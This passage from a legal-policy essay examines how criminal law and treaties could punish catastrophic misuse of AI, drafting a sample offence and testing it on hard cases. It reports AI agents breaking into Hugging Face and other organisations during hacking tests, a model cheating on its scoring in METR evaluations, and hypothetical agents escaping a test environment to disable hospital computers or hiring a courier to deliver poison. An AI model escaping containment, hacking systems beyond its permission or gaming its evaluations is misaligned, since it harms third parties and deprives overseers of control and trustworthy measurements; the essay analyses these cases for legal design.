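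Negligence looks more plausible but is far from certain. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil thinks the best argument against OpenAI is that it was unreasonable to relax the safeguards. He doubts this would succeed, given what the company knew at the time and the value of testing a less restricted model. By contrast, Mondaq reported that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, apparently because a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left the models connected to the internet. Courts are used to judging mistakes of that kind and can do so without a theory of AI behaviour.

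In the first lawsuit, filed on 29 September, the legal non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The suit relies on a state law, in force since January, under which a defendant may not argue that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Even with that argument barred, the plaintiff must still show that a person or company acted "knowingly", as the computer crime law requires. Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) suggests that existing law may have no clear-cut answer on this point.

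### Corporate fault, a duty to prevent and strict liability

A legislator who wants to hold someone responsible for such an attack can look for fault in the company as a whole. In a laboratory, one team might know that the test environment leaks, another might know that the model tends to work around restrictions, and a third might approve the test without hearing from either. No individual employee would be reckless. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew. Australia's federal criminal code goes further and lets prosecutors prove a company's recklessness from a corporate culture that tolerated or encouraged the offence. Both rules would help against a badly run laboratory, but they would do little if nobody there had any of the relevant knowledge.

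A duty to prevent does not depend on what anyone knew. Under section 7 of Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company had adequate procedures to stop bribery. The section requires a person to have committed a bribery offence, so a version for AI would have to describe an event instead, such as a system under the company's control gaining unauthorised access to other people's computers and creating a serious risk to life. The company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. In July 2026 there was little settled practice by which to judge OpenAI's precautions. The next company will find it harder to say it was surprised, because, as Calo said, proving that such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

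Under strict liability, defendants are liable whatever precautions they took. Weil compares AI companies to people who keep wild animals and must pay for the damage if a tiger escapes, however good the cage was. He argues that victims could rarely prove negligence when the defendant holds the evidence and even developers cannot verify whether a model is safe. English private law already imposes strict liability in some cases, such as defective products, and Out-Law reports that a British taskforce considered how it might apply to harm from AI.

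His argument is persuasive for compensation but much less so for criminal punishment. Strict criminal liability is hard to reconcile with the mental link that the European Court of Human Rights requires, and it usually carries modest fines, as in pollution cases. It could also discourage companies from searching their records for incidents, because they would face automatic conviction for whatever they found. Anthropic found its three break-ins through such a search of its test records after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the victims had not noticed anything.

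A duty to prevent and strict liability can work together. The duty, with a defence of reasonable precautions, suits criminal law, while strict liability can provide compensation for victims. Prison would be reserved for individuals who were at least reckless. The British bill contains none of this. It would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in itself unless the models were superintelligent, although it might have covered the training that made them good at hacking.

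### Testing, medicine and defence

An offence aimed at reckless developers can also cover people whose work makes a catastrophe less likely. The American biological weapons statute, 18 U.S.C. 175, addresses this problem by making liability depend on purpose. It is a crime to knowingly possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that, in the circumstances, is not reasonably justified by a "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose". "Prophylactic" covers vaccines, and "protective" covers detectors and masks. The statute adds "bona fide research" to the peaceful purposes listed in the Biological Weapons Convention.

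If applied to AI, this wording would protect most people doing legitimate work. A laboratory that measures how accurately a model answers questions about pathogens is doing research. A security company that trains a model to find flaws before criminals do has a protective purpose, and a hospital's drug-design program has a peaceful one. The wording would allow an army to build defences, but not an AI system for spreading disease.

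The words "bona fide", meaning in good faith, leave more room for dispute. Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, kept harmless bacteria at home for exhibitions about biotechnology. Federal agents investigated him for bioterrorism in 2004, after police responding to his wife's death noticed his laboratory equipment. A grand jury charged him only with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. An amateur who tests AI models at home might be investigated and charged in a similar way.

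The British draft has no exception for research, medicine, the armed forces or intelligence, and its ban binds the Crown. The ban could severely affect the government's AI Security Institute. To find out how dangerous a model could become, testers sometimes train it further in a dangerous skill. That looks like facilitation under section 7, and good intentions would be no defence. Staff at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, would have the same problem if they improved a model's ability to break into foreign networks. Even the bill's inspectors, who may "operate, test and interact with" a suspect system, would have to rely on an implied exception if the system turned out to be superintelligent.

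Sobel gives the armed forces no exemption, on the grounds that a superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as well as everyone else. If so, an army should not own one any more than a company should. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That exclusion made the Act easier for governments to accept, but in a law against catastrophic use it would exempt the organisations with the most money and the strongest motive to build dangerous systems. Sobel's approach is sound for superintelligence, but it is hard to defend for the listed capabilities, because the government needs to study hacking to resist it.

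Broad exceptions carry the opposite danger. The International Whaling Commission halted commercial whaling from 1986, but its founding convention let governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Japan issued such permits and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice considered a Japanese programme that had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it. The Court accepted that the programme involved science in a broad sense. But it held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits were not "for purposes of scientific research", because the programme's design was not reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

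An AI company could use a research exception in the same way, and with less effort. It could train a model that is expert in virology, say that it wants to learn how dangerous such models are, publish a short safety report, and then sell the model to drug companies. The model it studied would also be the model it sold, so an inspector would find no surplus beyond what the research needed. The company might even be sincere, since safety research can also lead to commercial products. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI safer, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

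The remedy is to make the exception depend on people's conduct as well as their stated purpose. Portugal took this approach in 2025, when it exempted security researchers from its hacking law if they do no more than is needed to find a flaw, report it promptly and seek no profit beyond their normal pay. An AI exception could require that the dangerous capability be no greater than the test needs, that the developer keep the model secure, and that nobody release it afterwards. A court could follow the whaling judgment and apply the first condition by comparing the size of the programme with the question it was meant to answer.

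Such an exception should also be limited to creating and testing the capability. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, which is the kind of work a research exception is meant to protect. If the exception had covered everything that happened during the test, it would also have excused the break-in.

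## Who may change a definition, and how a breach is shown

AI changes faster than legislatures can amend statutes, so a definition based on a particular test or amount of computing power may be out of date within months. Drafters can let a minister, agency or treaty body update it, but people who risk prosecution then need some way to learn of each change in time. A prosecutor also has to prove that a model met the definition on the relevant day, but competent testers can get very different results from the same model.

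### How Novichok joined the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quick procedure for changing its schedules of chemicals. An ordinary amendment requires a special conference at which no member state votes against it, followed by ratification. To change a schedule, a member sends a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to assess its consequences. The 41-member Executive Council must recommend adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If it recommends adoption and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If any member objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all members, which can decide it by a two-thirds majority. The change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval.

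Members first used the procedure to update the schedules after the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018. According to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted their proposal on 16 October 2018. Russia objected at first, but Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position after other states accepted its own proposal to list further chemicals. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) records that the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. They took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research.

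The process took 600 days. The delay did little harm because the convention already banned Novichok weapons, listed or not. An AI law that banned only what it listed would not have that protection. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given level of AI ability would fall to about a sixth of its starting level in 600 days.

National statutes incorporate the convention's list of chemicals in different ways. Kiribati's chemical weapons Act (available on PacLII) defines the convention to include amendments that bind the country "from time to time". A decision in The Hague can therefore change Kiribati's law without a vote in its parliament. The Act also prints a copy of the convention, but a chemist who relied on that copy might miss chemicals added to the list later.

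### Brussels and Westminster

Under Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the compute threshold above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. It does so when better algorithms or hardware have made the old figure obsolete. After consulting experts from the member states, it adopts a new figure and notifies the European Parliament and the Council. Either can block the change within three months, or six if one of them extends the period, but neither can rewrite it. Either can also take this power away from the Commission.

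The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. It notifies the provider directly, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. This gives the provider better warning than a published threshold would, but a competitor with a similar model can't tell whether its own model will be designated next. A provider that breaches the resulting duties can be fined, but the Act does not provide for prison sentences.

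ControlAI's draft British bill gives the Home Secretary a similar power, but with much heavier penalties attached. The minister can use regulations to add to the listed capabilities and to the "accelerants", which are research objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The draft requires the minister to specify automated AI research as the first accelerant. Anyone who intentionally engages in work of a specified kind can go to prison for life.

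British regulations usually follow one of two procedures. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses of Parliament must approve them. Under the negative procedure, they stand unless one House votes to annul them, which the Commons last did in 1979. The draft requires the affirmative procedure for new capabilities and is evidently meant to require it for new accelerants too. But section 6(5) applies it to regulations "under subsection (5)", which is itself, although the power is in subsection (4). On a literal reading, new accelerants would follow the negative procedure, the bill's default, and a minister could, without a parliamentary vote, create an offence punishable by life imprisonment. A court would probably correct such an obvious slip, especially since the correction would favour the defendant.

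The rules on precautions have stronger safeguards. Before making these rules, the Home Secretary must give Parliament a written assessment of the threats that explains how each precaution reduces them and why the rules restrict no more than necessary. The Home Secretary must review this assessment at least every six months. However, the Home Secretary also sets the maximum fine for ignoring the precautions, by regulations that need no vote.

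### Redefining research

Scher and colleagues would delegate even more in their draft agreement on superintelligence. The draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. It lists four kinds: better or more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that work outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. A Research Controls division within the agreement's technical body decides which restricted research states must monitor and which they must prohibit, and it can change the definition of restricted research. Each member state must penalise violations domestically, and the commentary on the draft suggests that the penalties may need to be severe.

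If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change which research is restricted. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. A researcher in Canada could therefore become a criminal through a decision in which her government had no vote. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has a council of fifteen states that decides by majority. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to pass a decision.

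The procedure for less urgent changes is unclear. Article VIII lets the technical body modify the definition of restricted research through the process in Article III, but Article VIII is missing from Article III's list of articles for which the body may propose changes. The version on the book's website includes Article VIII in the list.

### A committee that decides what is a crime

A researcher convicted under such a system could fairly complain that a committee, rather than a legislature, had made her work criminal. The committee might reverse its decision the next month. Companies that want looser limits would also put pressure on it, while its more cautious members might see little risk to themselves in banning too much.

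American law already lets an official create crimes in this way, within limits. In the 1980s Congress allowed the Attorney General to ban new drugs temporarily. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, convicted of making a drug called Euphoria, argued that only Congress could make the drug illegal. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected their argument. The Attorney General had to find an imminent hazard to public safety, consider three listed factors and publish a notice thirty days before the ban. A ban lasted one year and could be extended by six months. A chemist could identify the banned substance, but AI researchers might disagree about whether a new training method materially advances towards superintelligence.

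American judges may resist an international committee's changes to a definition more than an Attorney General's. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, were not enforceable American law. It reasoned partly that letting an international body make such law would raise constitutional problems. Congress would probably have to adopt each new definition of restricted research, or let an American agency do so.

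Applying changes only to later conduct, as the ban on retroactive punishment requires, does not protect someone whose conduct continues after the change. Suppose a company lawfully starts a research programme in May, and regulations that take effect on 1 June classify that kind of research as an accelerant. Under section 15 of the British draft, the company then commits the offence on each day the programme continues. It would need time to stop safely, but the draft does not guarantee any.

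A notice period would provide that time, but it would also encourage developers to finish whatever was about to become illegal. For real emergencies, an order to a named company seems better than an overnight change to the criminal law. The British draft also lets the Home Secretary direct a developer to stop an activity for up to six months, even if the developer has broken no rule. The direction must specify the activity and the grounds, so the recipient knows exactly what is forbidden. Ignoring it carries up to two years in prison. Scher and colleagues include a similar power to pause a training run, which would deal with many emergencies that might otherwise require a new definition.

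Legislative approval would answer the complaint about democracy. But it takes time, and British MPs have rarely used their power to reject regulations since 1979. A workable compromise might copy American drug law, so that a new definition took effect after thirty days and expired after a year unless the legislature voted to keep it.

Researchers could also ask for a ruling before they begin. Under the draft agreement, the Research Controls division responds to questions about what is restricted, but it has no deadline and its answers do not bind prosecutors. America's foreign bribery law offers a better model. A company can describe a planned transaction to the Attorney General, who must reply within thirty days, and a favourable reply creates a presumption that the conduct is lawful. An AI researcher might still hesitate to ask, because she would have to describe her method and the technical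 body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. A Japanese laboratory, for example, could be revealing its method to two competitors.

These safeguards work only if the main text limits what the committee can change. Letting it lower a compute threshold or add a pathogen to a list is fairly safe, because people can look up the result. If it can modify the definition of forbidden research, people will find it much harder to tell what is forbidden.

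### One model with two scores

A capability threshold is less definite than a compute threshold because it depends heavily on how testers measure the capability. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions. Software called a harness passes the puzzles to the model and keeps track of what has happened. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% with a harness that treats all companies' models alike and 99.9% with one that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

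If a statute restricted any model that scored above 80%, Astra would be restricted when tested with the second harness but not with the first. The first score is better for comparing models, but the second may be closer to what a well-equipped user could achieve, which is what matters if the law is about danger.

METR's June 2026 post on the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, contains a much larger discrepancy. A time horizon of ten hours means the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. The estimate for Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

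The range is so wide because a time horizon comes from a curve fitted to results on tasks of different lengths. In simplified form, the chance of success at a task that takes a person *t* hours is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *h* is the horizon, and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. An invented model with *b* = 0.5 that succeeds at 55% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of about 12 hours. If the testers make a modest change to the scoring and accept the cheated attempts as well, raising success to 80%, the horizon becomes 128 hours, more than ten times as long.

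METR said its June figures for Sol were not robust, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A defence lawyer could raise doubt just by reading those warnings to the jury. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), American federal judges deciding whether to admit scientific evidence consider a method's error rate and whether specialists generally accept it. If a judge admitted two reasonable measurements, one above and one below a legal limit, the jury should acquit unless the statute specified which one counted.

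### Presumptions, certified tests and compute records

The draft agreement presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Such a presumption lets the prosecution avoid measuring capability, but a defendant who wanted to rebut it at a criminal trial would have to use the same unreliable capability tests, and any remaining doubt would count against him. That may be tolerable when the penalty is the loss of a licence, but it is much harder to justify when the penalty is life imprisonment.

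Certified tests would leave the burden of proof on the prosecution. English drink-driving law requires the police to use an approved type of breath tester and take two samples, and only the lower reading counts. An AI statute could similarly specify the test harness, the number of attempts and how to treat cheating, and count only the lowest result from the approved methods. Astra's score would then be 62.7%. A company could exploit this rule by leaving its best tools out of the test, so the approved methods should include every tool it supplies to customers.

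An approved test for AI would also become outdated much faster than a breath test. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, so a legislator might have thought a limit of 50% was far off. The British draft lets the Home Secretary prescribe tests and thresholds as evidence that a capability has improved, "but not conclusive evidence". This protects defendants from a bad test, but it also means that passing a prescribed test does not rule out prosecution.

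Secrecy is a further problem for certified tests. The British draft keeps the details of inspectors' tests confidential, so a defence expert could not repeat a test or check its scoring. If a prosecution depended on the result, a judge would probably have to order disclosure or exclude the evidence to keep the trial fair.

Compute records, such as the registers that the British draft requires of suppliers, are easier to check, and deliberately concealing them carries up to two years in prison. Suppose a supplier's register shows that a company used 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. At 990 trillion operations a second, the chips could have performed at most 2.57 × 10²⁴ operations. But chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they did useful work 40% of the time, the total was 1.03 × 10²⁴, just above the draft agreement's limit on training of 10²⁴, while at 35% it was 0.90 × 10²⁴,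 below the limit. A prosecutor would therefore need the company's own logs as well as the supplier's register.

Even perfect records show only how much computing a company used and perhaps what it was for. They can prove that the company trained a model without permission, but not that the model could help someone make a virus. Proving an offence based on capability would still require tests of the model or direct evidence, such as answers it gave.

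### Who interprets the treaty

Governments can disagree about a definition even if they accept the same test results. Under the draft agreement, a state that suspects another of a breach can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the Executive Council decides whether there was a violation. It can then demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend military action. But its decisions normally require consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, leaving no effective way to settle the disputes most likely to wreck the agreement.

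The International Court of Justice could be one, but it is slow. Ukraine brought its case against Russia under the terrorist financing convention in January 2017 and waited seven years for the judgment on what "funds" meant. A treaty could use both, with the Council making provisional decisions within days and the Court later settling what disputed terms mean.

If a state has credible evidence that another is doing prohibited work aimed at superintelligence, the draft lets it sabotage or bomb the facilities as a last resort, before anyone else has ruled. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but the attacker may have a veto there. The draft also provides that attacks meeting its conditions are not to be construed as "an act of aggression". States outside the agreement would not have accepted that exception, and a court trying the crime of aggression might not accept it.

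The UN Institute for Disarmament Research plans to publish a lexicon of AI security terms, which might prevent some of these disagreements. It published a similar one for space security in 2023. Such a lexicon cannot bind a court by itself, but negotiators could adopt particular entries in their treaty. They should cite a dated edition, so that the institute's later revisions don't change the definition of a crime.

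### Relaxing the limits and leaving

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a limit on computation should end. He finds that none of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties he examined specifies conditions for ending the treaty entirely. They mostly regulate what happens when a state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

He argues that a good condition for relaxing an AI limit should reflect whether the danger has passed, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper. States must be able to verify that it has been met, and it should leave them some freedom to act alone. Precedent in earlier treaties also helps. These aims conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but is a poor measure of the danger, and developers might spend the final months preparing to train larger models. The absence of AI accidents is easier to check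 than progress in safety research, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an accident.

States may also want the limits for different reasons, such as preventing engineered pandemics, mass unemployment or systems that escape control. Progress on one of these dangers would then persuade some governments to relax the agreement but not others. Limits based directly on dangerous capabilities could avoid the need for a separate relaxation condition, but Finke notes that nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that would withstand deliberate evasion.

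Finke recommends imposing the limits first and defining the conditions for relaxing them later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If the states could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The Rome Statute also left a definition for later, and disagreement over it kept the crime of aggression inactive. Under Finke's plan, disagreement would end the limits, so a state that wanted them gone could refuse both the conditions and the extension. He suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, which would reduce this risk but might deter other states from joining.

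Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He bases the figure on the fastest that a frontier data centre has been built, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice and would make the departing state surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Four months is more attractive to a government nervous about joining, but it gives the remaining members little time to respond if a leading AI power leaves.

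Withdrawal ends a state's duties to the other members, but it doesn't automatically repeal the criminal laws the state passed to carry out the treaty. A researcher could still face prosecution for work that her government had decided to resume. The implementing statute should therefore specify whether its offences continue after withdrawal, and what happens to people already charged.

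## A sample offence tested on hard cases

The parts of a prohibition are easier to judge together than one at a time. The offence and treaty article below are illustrations, and no government or organisation has proposed them.

### The draft

> **Catastrophic use of AI**
>
> (1) A person commits an offence if they use an AI system to do a listed act, the act causes mass harm or creates a serious risk of it, and the person intends mass harm or is reckless about it.
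>
> (2) The listed acts are:
> (a) developing, producing, acquiring or releasing a biological agent, toxin, toxic chemical or radioactive material, except for a lawful purpose and in a type and quantity consistent with that purpose;
> (b) impairing a computer that a service named in the Schedule depends on, without the consent of whoever is entitled to control that computer.
>
> (3) The lawful purposes are medicine, farming, industry, peaceful research, protection against the materials in (2)(a), and testing whether AI systems are dangerous.
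>
> (4) "Mass harm" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage and lost income at 2026 prices, from one attack or from several that belong to one plan.
>
> (5) Whether a risk is serious depends on both its likelihood and the scale of the harm. A person is reckless if they are aware of a risk and taking it is unreasonable in the circumstances they know of.
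>
> (6) An "AI system" is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs.
>
> (7) A minister may add services to the Schedule if the legislature approves. An addition applies only to acts done at least thirty days later.

> **Treaty article**
>
> (1) Each Party shall make the conduct described above a crime under its own law.
>
> (2) No Party shall use an AI system to do a listed act that causes mass harm or creates a serious risk of it.
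>
> (3) The Parties may add services to the Schedule by a two-thirds vote. A Party shall apply an addition to individuals once its own legislature has adopted it.

The first paragraph of the treaty article follows a standard pattern. A Council of Europe (2022) draft on AI and criminal law, for example, begins "Each Party shall adopt such legislative and other measures as may be necessary".

| Choice | Reason |
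|---|---|
| A broad definition of "AI system" | The acts and the harm already narrow the offence, so it does no damage if the definition covers spam filters. |
| Listed acts instead of the word "catastrophic" | A lawyer can recognise a toxic chemical or a hospital's computer before any court has interpreted the offence. |
| More than 50 people or $1 billion | Three American states already use these figures, although for company reporting and not for crimes. |
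| Several attacks count together | Otherwise an attacker could stay below the threshold by splitting one plan into parts. |
| "Causes or creates a serious risk" | Police can act before anyone dies. |
| Intention or recklessness | People who cause harm by pure accident should not face long prison sentences. |
| Lawful purposes | Vaccine makers and chemical factories need dangerous materials, as the general purpose criterion in the weapons treaties recognises. |
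| A Schedule of services | Anyone can look up whether it includes water supply, and legislators can extend it without rewriting the crime. |
| One wording for the offence and the treaty | States usually extradite a suspect only if both countries treat the conduct as a crime. |

The risk wording has a British precedent in section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act, *Unauthorised acts causing, or creating risk of, serious damage* (2015). The draft omits loss of control because the term has no agreed meaning that a court could apply.

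### A recipe that nobody uses

Five members of a sect ask a chatbot how to make a deadly virus, and it gives them a usable protocol. They never order any materials, and police find the conversation three months later.

The draft does not cover them. The only arguable word is "developing", and its object is a biological agent, which a set of instructions is not. Britain's *Biological Weapons Act 1974* has the same limit, since it forbids people to "develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain" an agent. Conspiracy law might cover the sect, but not a lone poisoner who asked the same question. A new clause would cover both:

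> A person commits an offence if they ask an AI system for instructions for a listed act, intending that someone use them to cause mass harm.

The section of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 headed *Use etc. of chemical weapons* also punishes preparation, but only preparation of a military nature by someone who intends to use a chemical weapon. Requiring intention protects a novelist or a curious student who types the same words.

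The drawback is that the crime consists of a question and a state of mind. Prosecutors would look for evidence of intent in the suspect's other messages, so police would want access to chat records and companies would have a reason to keep them. A court might also imprison someone with violent fantasies who would never have acted on them. A lower maximum sentence would help, as would a defence for people who freely give up the plan, like the one the American Model Penal Code allows for attempts. That defence would protect sect members who changed their minds, but not those who stopped because they could not find a laboratory.

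### A team that tests the model

A government institute tests the same model before release. Its staff switch off the safeguards, ask hundreds of questions about the virus and train the model further to see how much better it gets.

The team is not guilty, which is the right outcome. Asking questions and training a model are not listed acts, and the new clause on instructions requires an intention to cause mass harm. The lawful purposes matter only if the team then checks the instructions in a laboratory. A small flask of a harmless virus would be consistent with testing the model, but a litre of live smallpox would not.

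The word "testing" is too narrow, however, because it leaves out an engineer who repairs a dangerous model and an investigator who reconstructs an attack. An amendment drafted for the US House of Representatives in June 2026 covers more kinds of work, including any with the purpose of "identifying, evaluating, testing, analyzing, preventing, investigating, or mitigating" specified AI risks. The sample offence could replace its last lawful purpose with "identifying, testing, investigating or reducing the dangers of AI systems".

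Almost every AI company does some of this work, so the wider wording would make false claims easier. A licence for testers would make such claims easy to check, but it would exclude outside researchers who find flaws that companies miss. The draft requires no licence and relies instead on the limit on types and quantities, which has no counterpart for software.

### Agents that nobody told to attack

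A company tests how well its AI agents can hack. The agents escape from the test environment and disable a hospital group's computers, and 60 patients die. Nobody at the company wanted or foresaw this.

The outcome depends on the words "a person... use an AI system to do a listed act" and on the mental element. The company used the agents for a test, and nobody there was aware of the risk, so nobody is guilty. This result is fair to the engineers, but it also lets off a company that took hardly any precautions.

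Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses this problem as a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Matthias argued that a manufacturer cannot foresee what a learning machine will do, so society must either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for some of its actions. Krook would close part of the gap with strict liability offences for developers whose systems harm the public. A duty to prevent, with a defence of reasonable precautions, is milder:

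> An organisation commits an offence if an AI system under its control does a listed act that causes mass harm or creates a serious risk of it, unless the organisation proves that it took reasonable precautions.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) rejects a standard of this kind. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, argues that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care. This argument, like Weil's comparison with escaped tigers, supports compensation better than it supports criminal punishment.

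Even with the defence, the clause makes an organisation prove its innocence on the main issue at trial. Some companies might respond by testing less, or by testing in another country. The clause would also miss most incidents so far. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access during a test. MeriTalk mentions no deaths in that case or in the better-known ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. A lower threshold would cover these break-ins, but they fit better in an ordinary hacking law.

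Krook describes a harder variant in which an agent hires people through online labour platforms. Suppose a man runs an agent on his own computer and gives it a lawful goal, and the agent pays a courier to carry a sealed package of poison into a ventilation room. The courier does not know what is inside, the man did not foresee the plan, and the developer does not control the man's copy of the agent. Nobody would be guilty under the revised draft. Krook would hold users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, which seems too harsh for an offence this serious.

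### Published weights

A firm's own testers warn that its new model can guide a novice through making a virus. The firm publishes the model's weights anyway. A year later a stranger uses a copy to kill 200 people.

The stranger is guilty, but the firm is not, because it published the model and did not "use" it for the attack. The duty to prevent does not apply either, since the firm lost control of the copies when it published the model. This outcome is hard to defend when the firm had a written warning.

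Weapons law often sets a lower mental standard for transferring a dangerous item than for making it. Under Ireland's *Biological Weapons Act 2011* (Law Reform Commission), making an agent for a hostile purpose is an offence only if done knowingly, but recklessness about that purpose is enough to convict someone who possesses or transfers the agent. Lawmakers have begun to consider suppliers of AI too. *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), by the law firm RPC, reports that the House of Lords voted in March for amendments making it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, but sees no immediate risk for developers. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) finds that under German law, a person who uses an image generator to make child abuse material is the main offender, and that whether those responsible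 for the model are also liable depends on the circumstances.

A clause for AI could read:

> A person commits an offence if they make an AI system available to others while aware of a serious risk that someone will use it to do a listed act and cause mass harm, and taking that risk is unreasonable.

"Make available" also covers a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers, so the provider that answered the sect could be liable.

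A firm that never tests its model will not be aware of the risk, so the clause needs an accompanying lesser offence of releasing a large model without the tests named in the Schedule. The Schedule would then list technical tests as well as services, and someone would have to keep them up to date. A jury would also have to weigh the benefits of open models, which small companies and independent safety researchers rely on, against a risk that experts may estimate very differently. Cautious firms might withhold harmless models because nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copied it.

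Recklessness at least has a time limit, because the court considers what the firm knew when it published the model. If someone finds a new way to extract dangerous knowledge from the model in 2030, the firm does not become guilty. Civil liability without fault needs an explicit cut-off. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers pay for foreseeable catastrophes caused by published weights, but only for five years after release. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in regulation.

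### A military unit and a power grid

A state's cyber unit sends AI agents to shut down a neighbour's power grid in winter, and 300 people die. Under the draft, only consent from whoever is entitled to control the grid's computers counts, so an order from the officers' own government is no defence. The officers are guilty if they intended mass harm or were reckless about it.

In peacetime this is the right result. In wartime it is too broad, because a power station that supplies an air base can be a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Under the draft, officers might commit a crime by disabling the station with an AI agent when they could lawfully have bombed it. Few armies would accept that, so the offence and the treaty article both need an exclusion:

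> This provision does not apply to an act in an armed conflict that complies with international humanitarian law.

The exclusion would not legalise poison or disease, since the laws of war forbid both as weapons.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights goes much further in exempting national security activities. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* quotes a clause that frees states from applying the convention to activities that protect their national security, "with the understanding" that those activities comply with international law. The convention therefore assumes compliance, whereas the sample clause makes it a condition.

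Courts would find that condition difficult to apply, because judges would need evidence about the air base to decide whether the grid was a lawful target, and both armies would probably keep that evidence secret. Intelligence agencies would also object to peacetime sabotage remaining a crime, and a similar dispute over states' own forces has blocked the general convention on terrorism. Even a clear offence may not lead to a trial. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included blackouts in Ukraine, but Russia does not extradite its citizens. Against a state, the second paragraph of the treaty article is therefore likely to be more useful than the offence, because other governments can respond to a breach without arresting anyone.

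### Calls for model legislation, and the texts that exist

Several groups have asked for model wording. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general treaty with a separate protocol on public safety, and listed writing model texts and testing the measures under different scenarios among the next steps. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* want lawyers to produce precise language that legislators could adopt, and The Future Society has held expert sessions on "measurable and enforceable" thresholds. The Council of Europe also asked one of its committees to draft an instrument on criminal liability for the use of AI, and expected it by the end of 2025.

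*Model Law on Artificial Intelligence and Crime* (Peralta, Velasco and Cassuto, 2025) is the existing text closest to the sample offence. It was written for a European Union programme that helps Latin American and Caribbean countries fight organised crime. The model law makes the use of AI a reason for a heavier sentence in crimes such as terrorism and killing, and creates an offence of using AI to attack critical infrastructure. The table compares it with the revised sample and with the Future of Life Institute's bill, which imposes only civil liability.

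| Case | Revised sample | Peralta and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
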